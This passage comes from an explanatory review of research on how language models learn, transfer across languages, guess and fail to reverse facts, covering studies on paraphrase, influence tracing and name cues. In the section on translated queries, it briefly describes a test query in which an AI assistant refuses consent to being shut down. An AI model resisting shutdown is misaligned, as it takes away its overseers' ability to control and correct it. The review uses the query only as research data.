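| LLaMA 3 8B, referencing | 100 | 98.8 | 84.0 |
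| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0 | 98.8 | 68.0 |

The gap remained in a larger model. LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned by a method that changes far fewer parameters, scored 42.5% on multiple-choice questions after training on narrative text and 100% after training on referencing text.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the probability models gave the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models trained on narrative text gave it about the same probability in both cases, although they gave it a much higher probability than a random city. In models trained on referencing text, the two probabilities differed.

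Their explanation is that learning the word statistics of narrative text is enough to minimize the training loss, so the model has no pressure to learn anything more. To test this, they trained the 8-billion-weight LLaMA model on narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and trained it again on the same text. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. This fits the explanation, though accuracy remained well below the result for referencing text.

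Ten wordings failed in this experiment, while five were enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's. The results don't conflict, because Allen-Zhu and Li asked only plain questions, and models trained on narrative text also scored 100% on plain questions here. So whether a model "knows" a fact it has read in many wordings depends partly on the test. The experiment is small, and Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, training on referencing text again made little difference on plain questions but helped with questions that combine facts.

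### Searching for a reworded fact

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query, so rewording the query should make it less accurate. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *FASTTRACK*. They used BM25 to search 10,000 training sentences with 100 factual queries, before and after a program paraphrased the queries. They already knew which sentences expressed each fact. Precision is the share of retrieved sentences that express the fact, and recall is the share of all sentences expressing the fact that the search retrieved.

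| Sentences retrieved | Precision, original | Precision, reworded | Recall, original | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The top result was correct 21 percentage points less often, but BM25 still ranked a correct sentence first for most queries, probably because a paraphrase usually keeps the names. For example, "The birthplace of Ilse Varn is Tolmin" shares its three rarest words with document 1.

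A referencing passage would be harder to identify. BM25 could find the passage about France and Paris, but that passage would match a query naming London as the capital about equally well.

Methods that compare gradients or text embeddings should work better on reworded text, because neither compares words directly. If a model uses the same weights to predict "Tolmin" in two differently worded sentences, the gradients of those sentences should point in similar directions. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that this is more likely once the model has linked the town to the name than while it is only reproducing memorised text. Embedding methods compare hidden states, which should be similar for sentences with similar meanings.

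The evidence in *FASTTRACK* is discouraging, though it covers only queries in their original wording. Chen and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall. BM25 reached 0.40, TracIn, a method that compares gradients without a Hessian, reached 0.02, and embeddings reached 0.01. But on a second dataset, which matched claims with evidence from Wikipedia, embeddings reached 0.48 and BM25 reached 0.55.

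The first dataset was awkward for TracIn, because each training sentence had one name blanked out for the model to fill in. TracIn tended to return sentences with the same missing word. For a query about the Comptroller of Maryland, one of its top results was a list of American states with "Maryland" blanked out. It also missed sentences that stated the right fact but had a different name blanked out. The scores count only supporting documents, so they don't show whether TracIn found documents that influenced the model.

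Chen and colleagues' own method, FASTTRACK, sorts the corpus into clusters with keywords and uses GPT-4 to check whether the sentences in matching clusters support the query. It reached an F1 of 0.72, and they report the same precision and recall after rewording. Like BM25, it does not use the model under study.

### Which wording taught the fact

Suppose the corpus has five supporting documents for Ilse Varn's birthplace, all biographies that give it as Tolmin but differ in wording and order. If the model can answer questions about her birthplace only because the wordings vary, then no single biography taught it the fact in a form it can use.

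The probes give a rough idea of what removing one biography would do. When everyone had a single biography in random order, a probe could predict the employer from the start of a biography 21.4% of the time. With two varied biographies per person the figure was 93.3%, and with five it was 99.9%. Accuracy therefore fell by 6.6 percentage points between five biographies and two, and by 71.9 points between two and one. The effect of removing a biography would depend on how many others remained, which makes it hard to divide the credit among them.

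Those models differed in how many biographies everyone had. If four of the five biographies were removed for Ilse Varn alone, the model might still answer questions about her, as it did for people with one biography once the corpus included celebrities. A search for supporting documents would return her remaining biography and none of the celebrities', even though accuracy on people with one biography was 4.4% without the celebrities' biographies.

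## Facts learned in one language and recalled in another

A translation is a rewording that may share no words with the original. No Slovenian document in the invented corpus mentions Ilse Varn, so a model that correctly answers a Slovenian question about her birthplace must have either guessed or used what it learned from English text. This conclusion is rarely possible for real facts, because they usually appear in the training data in several languages. A correct answer in Korean may come from Korean text, English text or both.

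### English text and translated queries

Early evidence came from influence scores. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues tested four models, with 810 million to 52 billion weights, on two English queries. One query, called "water", completes a simple factual sentence. The other, "shutdown", is a dialogue in which an AI assistant does not consent to being switched off. For each model and query, they took the ten English training passages with the highest scores. They then translated the query into Korean and Turkish by hand and scored the same ten passages against the translations. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

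This was part of a broader change. As models grew, their high-ranking passages went from sharing the query's wording to sharing its meaning. One query was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. A high-ranking passage for the 810-million-weight model came from a legal dispute about the clips that hold an elevator car, while one for the 52-billion-weight model worked out an average number of friends. Simple facts were a partial exception. For a query stating that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. But an English passage shares hardly any words with a Korean query, so it can only help through its meaning.

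The evidence is thin, because only one of the two queries was a factual statement. The scores are also estimates. Grosse and colleagues picked the passages for their influence on the English query, so other passages may have influenced the Korean query more. The experiment didn't measure recall, so it is unclear whether any of the models could complete the Korean sentence about water correctly.

### Removing facts from Persian text

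Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested recall across languages directly. They started with a model of 572 million weights trained only on English text and code, then trained it further on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text. They mixed in 8.3 billion tokens of English and code so that the model would not forget what it had already learned. A correct answer in Persian could come from a fact learned in English, a fact learned from the Persian text, or a surface cue such as an Iranian name. Oji and colleagues tried to block the last two.

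They first collected 500 facts in a dataset called SIFT, with 25 facts for each of 20 relations. The subjects of 386 facts are known around the world, such as Albert Einstein, and the other 114 come from the Persian-speaking world. A native speaker checked the facts and wrote the Persian test sentences. Oji and colleagues then trained one model on the full Persian corpus and one on each of four altered versions:

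- **Co-occurrence removal** deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact, 0.61% of the Persian tokens.
- **Subject removal** deleted every sentence that named a subject, 8.50% of the tokens.
- **Subject replacement** swapped those sentences for neutral ones, so the model still saw the Persian name but not the fact.
- **Random removal**, the control, deleted 7.79% of the tokens but kept every sentence that named a subject or object from SIFT.

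To reduce the value of surface cues, they had the model choose between the correct object and four "hard" candidates. For a capital, the hard candidates included other large cities in the same country and the capitals of its neighbours. For an Iranian's birthplace, the candidates were other Iranian cities. An easier version drew the four wrong candidates at random from the other objects of the same relation.

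The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Persian. "Transfer" is the accuracy on facts the model got right in English, and "non-transfer" is that on facts it got wrong in English, both with hard candidates.

| Persian training text | Hard candidates | Random candidates | Transfer | Non-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full corpus | 46.6 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
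| Random removal | 47.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Co-occurrence removal | 40.0 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Subject removal | 32.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Subject replacement | 28.0 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

Random removal made almost no difference, so the smaller amount of text does not explain the drops in the other rows. Co-occurrence removal lowered the score on hard candidates by 6.6 points, and subject removal lowered it by another 7.6. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned some facts from documents that name the subject and the object in separate sentences. The filter of Sindlinger and colleagues could also miss such documents.

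### How many facts crossed over

The model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, somewhat above the 20% expected from blind guessing. After subject removal, accuracy was 6.4 points above this baseline, or 32 more correct answers out of 500.

After subject removal, the model got 258 facts right in English and 103 of these right in Persian too. For the facts it got wrong in English, its Persian accuracy was 24.4%. At that rate, it would have got about 63 of the 258 right in Persian without any help from English, so the other 40 or so, 15% of the facts it knew in English, are probably the result of transfer.

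This estimate could be too high, because some facts may be easy in both languages for other reasons, such as having a very common object. Oji and colleagues point out that the model with no Persian training shows almost no gap between the two groups of facts (27.5% against 24.1%). But that model had not learned to read Persian, so it had little chance to benefit from easy facts.

It could also be too low, because subject removal deletes the Persian form of a name along with the facts about its bearer. The model may therefore have learned where Einstein died but not how his name is written in Persian. Subject replacement should have solved this problem, but its results depend on the test format. Compared with subject removal, accuracy was 4.4 points lower when the test used statements and 2.9 points higher on average when it used questions and answers.

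Facts about subjects that were common in the English training data transferred better. After subject removal, transfer accuracy was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, accuracy was 51% after subject removal, compared with 82% for the model trained on the full Persian corpus.

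The subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. Transfer accuracy was 25.0% for these subjects and 41.5% for the others. The 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts that the model recalled in English, six of which it also recalled in Persian.

### Model size and script

The small amount of transfer in this experiment is about what Grosse and colleagues' scores would suggest for a model of this size. The Persian model is smaller than their smallest one, in which English passages hardly affected the translated queries. They reported that influence grew with model size, so a model with 52 billion weights could behave differently. English and Persian also share no letters, and Oji and colleagues did not test a second language written in the Latin alphabet.

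The two experiments also measured different things. An English passage can make a Korean answer more probable without making it the most probable one. The passage can also get a high score when the model has already learned the answer from Korean text, since Grosse and colleagues did not remove Korean text from the training data. Their result therefore supports the claim that English documents affect a large model's behavior in other languages, but not that those documents are enough for it to recall a fact in those languages.

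Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret because the researchers did not control the training data. ECLeKTic, a benchmark by Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), tests models on facts that only one language edition of Wikipedia covers, using questions in other languages. According to Oji and colleagues, its results show that larger models recall more facts overall but are not much better at transferring them. They object that the benchmark favours facts about rare subjects and those tied to one culture, which their own results show are the least likely to transfer. Another problem is that a fact missing from the Korean Wikipedia may still be on other Korean websites. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) tested nine models with up to 12 billion weights. Larger models generally coped better when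 a question introduced its subject indirectly, but the study did not test transfer between languages.

### Learning facts in twelve languages at once

Most multilingual models are pretrained on several languages at once. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an OLMo model with 7 billion weights on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many checkpoints during pretraining. For each language, they also counted the training documents that named both a fact's subject and its object.

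Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then hardly improved. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much earlier, while Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish kept improving. Turkish uses the same alphabet as English but is not related to it. Greek levelled off early despite being related to English, and it has its own alphabet, so script seems to matter more than language family.

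Across all languages, the share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the document count (correlation 0.93). This suggests that the model learned most facts directly in each language. But some answers were correct despite low counts, and Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English.

The cutoff they used for a low count makes this hard to judge. For each language, they chose the count that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In Arabic it was 3,485 documents, and 209 of the 210 correct answers fell below it. But the model could plausibly have learned a fact with 3,000 Arabic documents from Arabic rather than English. The cutoff is so high because the model got most of the Arabic facts wrong, which makes a rule that almost always predicts failure right 83% of the time. The number of "low-frequency" successes therefore does not measure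 how much transfer took place.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence from the model's hidden states. They compared the hidden states for each question with those for its English version, excluding facts whose object is spelled the same in both languages. These pairs were more similar for low-count facts that the model got right than for those it got wrong. Transfer would explain this, but the model may also have understood some questions better than others. The low-count successes were also concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, where guessing is easiest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to change the training corpus to show cause and effect, which they did not do.

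### Shared names and shared answers

Another way to test transfer is to use text that the model can't have been trained on in the target language. For *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy, languages in which they had found no published translations of the books. When asked for the title and author, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right for 69.4% of the new translations and 92.3% of the English originals. On the harder task of filling in a masked character name, it was right for 6.3% of the new translations and 38.6% of the originals.

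Much of the success on the easier task depended on character names. Averaged over all the models tested, masking the passage's one character name lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 6.7% on the new translations and from 63.8% to 33.6% in English. Masking damages the text, but accuracy was about as low on translated passages that never contained a name, so the damage is probably not the main reason for the drop. Shuffling all the words of the translated passages lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

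A model can name the book by recognising "Alice" and a few other words, without understanding the Sesotho sentence they appear in. It still learned the link between the name and the book from its training data, most likely from English text. But the result gives little evidence about whether the model could recall the fact if the name were spelled differently.

Shared spellings in the answers can have a similar effect. In the dataset used by Liu and colleagues, 341 of the 1,197 French answers are spelled exactly as in English. For the capital of France, the model can produce "Paris" from an association it learned in English, without knowing a French name for the city. Shared spellings also affect the document counts, since a page containing "France" and "Paris" may be in either language. When Liu and colleagues excluded facts whose subject and object names were the same in two languages,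 the relationship between frequency and recall stayed much the same. None of the Arabic answers match the English spelling, so a correct Arabic answer can't be a copied English string.

Names can also reveal an answer when the spelling is completely different. With hard candidates, the Persian model trained after subject removal had a lower transfer accuracy on facts about Persian-related subjects than on other facts. With random candidates, its accuracy was higher on the Persian-related subjects, at 55.2% against 48.7%. Oji and colleagues explain that a Persian name suggests an Iranian city, and random candidates rarely include more than one. Testing with random candidates could therefore make facts about Persian figures appear to transfer from English especially well.

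### Searching only in the language of the question

A tracing method that searches only documents in the language of the question will miss any documents in other languages from which the model learned the fact. In the subject-removal experiment, searching the Persian text for a sentence that names the subject should find nothing, even for the 103 facts the model got right in both languages, though the English corpus may contain many documents that support them.

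BM25 can search all languages at once. For a Slovenian question about Ilse Varn, it would still find document 1 by matching her name. If the question were in Persian script, document 1 would score zero unless someone translated the question first.

Influence methods can run into the same problem, because a quick word search often narrows the corpus first, and this would remove most foreign-language documents before the influence method scored them. Grosse and colleagues used such a filter for some of their searches and noted that it favours passages that share tokens with the query. For most of their analyses, they instead scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages.

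An example from a different task shows the risk of searching training data in only one language. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, fine-tuned a multilingual model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 2,000 examples in each of five languages, and then ranked the examples by influence with TracIn. One Spanish test pair listed the same organisations in two different orders. The three most influential training examples also contained reordered lists, but they were in German, English and French, so a search limited to Spanish would have missed them. When they removed the most influential examples and retrained the model, it became less confident in its correct answers, so the rankings reflected some real effect. However, the task did not involve recalling facts, and the same training sentences appeared in all five languages,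 which may have made sharing between languages easier.

A search in every language will nearly always find an English document that supports a well-known fact, but finding one doesn't show that a Persian answer came from it. When Oji and colleagues deleted the Persian sentences about the subjects but kept all the English text, accuracy on hard candidates fell by 14.2 points.

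## Correct answers guessed from names and surface cues

In the Persian experiment, a Persian-sounding name could make an Iranian city the likely answer even if the model knew nothing else about the person. If that city was correct, the answer was a **guess**, which here means a correct answer that the model would also have given for another subject with a similar name or of the same type. For example, a model that correctly places Ilse Varn in Slovenia is guessing if it would also place an invented Marta Varn there.

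An answer based on knowledge or valid inference depends on the particular subject. A model that has learned where each person was born gives "Tolmin" for Ilse and another town for a Varn born elsewhere. A model that combines documents 1 and 2 answers "Slovenia" for Ilse, but the same reasoning leads to "Italy" for a Varn born in Trieste.

"Type" has to mean only what the question reveals, such as whether the subject is a person or an orchestra. If it included facts the model has learned, "people born in Tolmin" would be a type, and the inference about Ilse would count as a guess.

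### Cases that test the definition

One example from Chang and colleagues is hard to classify. Their largest model correctly named Dutch as the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. The training passage with the highest influence score says he was born in Amsterdam in 1877 and had Dutch ancestors, but it doesn't mention his language. If the model relied on his birthplace, it used a fact about him and might have answered differently for someone with a similar name born in Paris. That isn't a guess as defined here, but it isn't a strictly valid inference either, because a child born in Amsterdam can grow up speaking another language. If the model only reacted to the "van" in his name, it guessed. The answer would be "Dutch" in both cases, so it can't show which cue the model used.

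A model can know a fact that it could also have guessed. It may well have read that the author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, but it would probably give the same answer for an unknown person with a Swedish name. The definition counts her case as a guess even if the model knows the fact. Swapping the subject therefore shows only that the model could have guessed. Determining whether it did guess requires evidence from inside the model or from its training data.

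A guess can also be very reliable. A model that places the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany because of the word "Munich" would do the same for any invented orchestra with Munich in its name. For real orchestras, this guess would nearly always be right.

In the opposite case, a model has learned only which words go together, as happened with the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on plain narrative text. This is poor knowledge of a fact, but not a guess, because the models had learned to link a particular city with a particular country.

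### Sorting answers by what they rest on

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) draws on two earlier studies. It uses two filters from Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020) for answers that a name gives away, either because the name contains the answer or because it suggests a place. It also uses the finding of Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, that the wording of a prompt can suggest an answer whoever the subject is. For example, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" only because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in its training data.

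Their method, PrISM, builds a separate set of test items for each model. They applied it to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and to the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. For each of seven relations, they gave the model at least five wordings of the same prompt and recorded its three most probable answers to each. They then formed three groups of factual answers:

- **Exact fact recall.** The subject is real and fairly popular, judged by Wikipedia page views. The answer is correct, appears among the top three for at least five wordings, and passes all the filters for surface cues.
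- **Heuristics.** The subject is invented, so the model can't know anything about it. The answer still appears for at least five wordings, and exactly one kind of cue explains it. For "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", GPT-2 XL answered "Japan".
- **Guesswork.** The subject is real but obscure, and the answer appears for only one wording.

To check for a name cue, Saynova and colleagues had the model complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and looked for its original answer among the ten most probable words. To check for a prompt cue, they replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and looked for the same answer.

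Only the items in the first group have to be correct, so PrISM doesn't show how many of a model's correct answers are guesses. Saynova and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a separate check, where they ran the filters on 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset widely used to study where models store facts. The filters flagged 510 answers, 335 for a prompt cue, 155 for a name cue and 20 for both. Another 478 had no detectable cue and concerned popular subjects, so they are the most likely to reflect knowledge. Most of the remaining 221 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

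Some of the flagged prompts practically contained the answer. One prompt about which sport a person plays ended in "the sport of ice". For the template "is affiliated with the religion of", the answer was "Islam" in every inspected example.

A flag means only that a cue was available, as in the Astrid Lindgren case, so 510 may overstate the number of guesses. But the filters also miss cues. With invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 stable answers that none of the filters flagged. It assigned "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, for example, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

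### Differences inside the model

Saynova and colleagues then tested whether a model computes these kinds of answers differently. One of their methods, attention knockout, stops information at other positions from reaching the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The table shows approximately how much this lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer. "Ordinary text" is a comparison group of Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact.

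| Kind of prediction | Subject blocked | Rest of the prompt blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | almost none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Recalled facts depended mostly on the subject. Blocking the subject had a small effect on answers guessed by heuristics, partly because that effect averages two patterns. Blocking made answers guessed from the prompt's wording more probable, while answers guessed from a name became only slightly less probable when the name was blocked, which is odd if the name suggested them. Saynova and colleagues say this needs further analysis.

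Their second method, causal tracing, scrambles the numbers that represent the subject and then restores the model's internal states one at a time. A state matters if restoring it brings back the original answer. For exact fact recall, the middle layers at the last token of the subject mattered most. No other group showed this peak, which earlier work had interpreted as the place where a model looks up a fact. For guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more.

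When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three factual groups in about equal numbers, the peak reappeared in the average, although two-thirds of the items did not have it. Researchers who select answers only for being correct could therefore attribute many guesses to the recall mechanism.

These internal differences may not settle a case like Astrid Lindgren's. A small classifier given only the causal-tracing results put 73% to 78% of held-out items in the correct one of four groups, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, however, it labelled 52 of 250 recall items as heuristics. The classifier may also have learned to recognise unfamiliar names or low confidence rather than guessing, because all the heuristic items have invented subjects, and the results changed when Saynova and colleagues used answers to which the model gave a low probability.

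### How TrackStar compares with word search

Training data offers another way to investigate guesses. If an answer rests on a name, the most influential documents should be about other people with that name. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, made it possible to look for them in a whole pretraining corpus, the 365 million passages of C4, a collection of English web text. It gives each training passage $z$ and query $q$ a corrected gradient $G$ and scores the pair by the angle between the two:

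$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

$V$ holds the average squared gradient of each weight, which the training program has already computed. Dividing by its square root stops a few weights with large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random matrix that compresses the result. $R$ measures how the compressed numbers vary together across examples, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the patterns that many examples share. Chang and colleagues calculated $R$ mainly from the test queries, so that a template's shared wording, such as "is located in the following country", would count for less.

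They ran 5,415 factual queries on the model with 8 billion weights and scored the results in two ways. The first score, mean reciprocal rank, measures how well a method finds supporting documents. It is the average over all queries, where a query scores 1 if the first supporting passage is at the top of the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The second score is the average rise in the answer's probability in the one-step test. Gecko, in the table, is a model that compares texts by meaning.

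| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without $R$ or scaling to length one | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. Poor choices by BM25 don't explain the gap. In a smaller search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, one more training step on the sentences marked in the dataset as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

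The one-step test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights along a passage's gradient and TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the query's. TrackStar also penalises passages whose content the model has already learned, which may include many of those that state the fact. Still, the test's design did not guarantee the result. The version in the last row of the table comes closest to directly predicting what one step will do, and the passages it selected had almost no effect.

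### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten passages for each query into those that state the fact, those that name both entities without stating it, those that match only one entity, and those that match neither. Matching part of a name, such as a surname, was enough for the third group. The mix depended on how many C4 passages name both entities of the fact:

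- For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the top ten stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name.
- For rarer facts, partial matches were more common.
- For facts with 10,000 or more, fewer of the top passages stated the fact or matched its entities.

The drop for the most frequent facts has two likely causes. Some of the test items are faulty, such as a question about which country "City" is in. The model learned other facts so early that their passages produce little gradient by the end of training. That may be why the top passage for the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a recording credit for an Amsterdam orchestra.

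Overall, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Text about Addis Ababa, for instance, may make a model more likely to give the city as the answer to any question about an Ethiopian. This seems to have happened when the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died there. Neither of the top two passages was about Shumye. The first was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia, and the second was a comment under a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Chang and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't know a person, it may fall back on associations between names and nationalities.

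The passage about Adama van Scheltema is different because it is about the man himself. Neither set of passages states the answer, so both examples count as failures under mean reciprocal rank.

The model also seems to guess when it is wrong. For 1,592 of the queries, its answer did not match the database, and Chang and colleagues traced these answers too. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the "wrong" answer, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, both Australia and the United Kingdom have a Victoria Park. But far more of the passages were partial matches, as one would expect if the model had guessed and missed.

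Influence and support overlapped more in larger models and in models with more training, as measured by TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. TrackStar's score for the largest model was still rising at 65,536 numbers per passage, the most the researchers could store, so it might have been higher with more storage.

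The study dates from 2024, and its models are weak by 2026 standards. Even the largest recalled only about a third of the facts. Models that recall more facts have fewer left to guess, so the trend may well have continued. But the evidence comes from three small models, and much larger ones probably still guess some facts about obscure people.

### Controls that expose guessing

One control is to make the wrong answers harder to eliminate. If the choices for Shumye's place of death were Addis Ababa, Paris and Lima, a model could pick Addis Ababa from his first name alone. Close distractors, such as other Ethiopian cities, remove that cue, as the hard candidates did in Persian. A model could still guess correctly if it prefers the capital for any Ethiopian. One correct answer therefore proves little, and researchers have to compare accuracy over many questions with the rate expected from chance.

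Changing the subject is a more direct test of whether an answer is a guess. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, matched each of 995 public figures with up to four other names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated name that fitted the same region and gender. They then gave three commercial models short texts about a person with one of these names and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket and country. In one condition, the text gave none of these details, and the models had the option of answering that they couldn't tell.

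GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless gave the public figure's real occupation in 17.0% of these cases. It did so in about 1% of cases when one letter of the name was changed, and never for unrelated names or names that shared only the first name or surname. The answers therefore came from knowledge about a particular person. All three models did, however, often infer gender from the name alone. The "can't tell" option probably suppressed many other guesses, so the model might still guess an occupation from a surname if it had to answer, despite the zero rates here.

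Invented names are imperfect controls. They show what a model outputs when it has learned nothing about the subject, but if the real name gets the same answer, the model may still have learned the fact. The model may also associate an invented name with someone famous, as happened with "Nina Schopenhauer". Names elsewhere in a question can also give away the answer, so Liu and colleagues invented names for the characters in the short stories they used to introduce the subjects of their questions indirectly.

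Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor substitute. Wang and Song told the models not to guess, but the models still claimed to recognise 5.1% to 19.9% of the unrelated names. Some of these claims could be true, because Wang and Song excluded only the names of fairly well-known people.

NameRank, introduced in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), is a stricter test of recall. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, projects and other entities, giving each entity's name and a short description, such as a job and a field. A model passed if another model judged that its answer contained at least one true, specific fact that nobody could guess from the question. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that passed.

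Li and Shi measured how high guessing alone scores on this scale by asking models about invented people, projects and papers. The average score was about 0.01 for the 41 people and projects and 0.06 for the four papers, whose titles made their topics easier to guess. Real people named only in the long contributor list of the GPT-5 system card averaged 0.09, so a few models seem to recall a little about some of them.

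A low floor shows that vague or invented biographies rarely earn credit, though 45 entities are too few to measure the floor precisely. The floor also depends on the judge. On a shared sample of answers, the usual judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave credit to 57%, and GPT-5.1 to 42%. The test gives no credit for real knowledge that could have been guessed, so a model that knew only that Astrid Lindgren was Swedish would score zero for her.

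Removing text from the training data can serve as another control. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted even sentences that named only one of a fact's entities if that entity was rare, which leaves a model little evidence besides the name. The other controls don't involve examining the training data, so they can show that an answer was guessable but not which documents made the guess likely.

### When the causes are documents about other people

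If the model guessed where Shumye died, the documents that caused its answer are those that linked "Alemayehu" with Ethiopia and Ethiopians with Addis Ababa. A tracing method that returns a biography of another Alemayehu has therefore found part of the real cause. If the corpus had a page that gave Shumye's place of death, BM25 would probably find it, even if the model had learned nothing from it. A reader who saw only that page would think the model knew the fact, but the other man's biography would give them a reason to check the answer.

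Some unexpected passages are noise, though, rather than evidence of a guess. When the model correctly said that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Repeating the one-step test with an invented name could help tell the two apart. If a training step on Mariam's biography made "Addis Ababa" more probable for Shumye and equally so for an invented Alemayehu, the passage would be contributing to a guess. If the step changed neither answer, the passage's high rank would be noise.

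Tests that count only supporting documents as correct treat both kinds of passage as errors, so they underrate influence methods when many of the answers are guesses. GPT-2 XL's correct answers on CounterFact may include many guesses, since the filters flagged 42% of them. Removing the flagged facts first would make the comparison with BM25 fairer, but it would also discard facts that the model recalls and could also have guessed.

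## Facts stated in one direction and asked in the other

The question "Who was born in Tolmin?" reverses the direction of document 1, "Ilse Varn was born in Tolmin". If the corpus mentions nobody else from Tolmin, a person who remembered document 1 could answer the question. A language model that can complete "Ilse Varn was born in" with "Tolmin" will often fail to answer it.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model shows the reversal curse if it trains on sentences of the form "A is B", with A always first, and learns to answer with B when a prompt names A, but fails to answer with A when a prompt names B. Berglund and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, when a prompt names B, training has not made the correct A any more probable than a random name.

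The reversal curse applies only to recall from the weights, so it doesn't show that a model can't infer "B is A" from "A is B". When Berglund and colleagues put the original statement in the prompt, with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed 96.67% to 100% of the facts. With the statement in the prompt, the model can copy the name from it. Without it, the model has to rely on the changes training made to its weights, which can help it answer one question but not the other.

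A fair test also needs a reversed question with a single answer. Thousands of people were born in Paris, so a model asked who was born there hasn't made a mistake if it doesn't name a particular person. Researchers therefore often use descriptions that fit only one person.

### Invented people and their descriptions

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the facts into three groups of 30. The name always came first in one group, and the description always came first in another. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Every fact had 30 wordings in each order used. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all three groups, then tested the two one-way groups with new prompts. The largest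 model, with 175 billion weights, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

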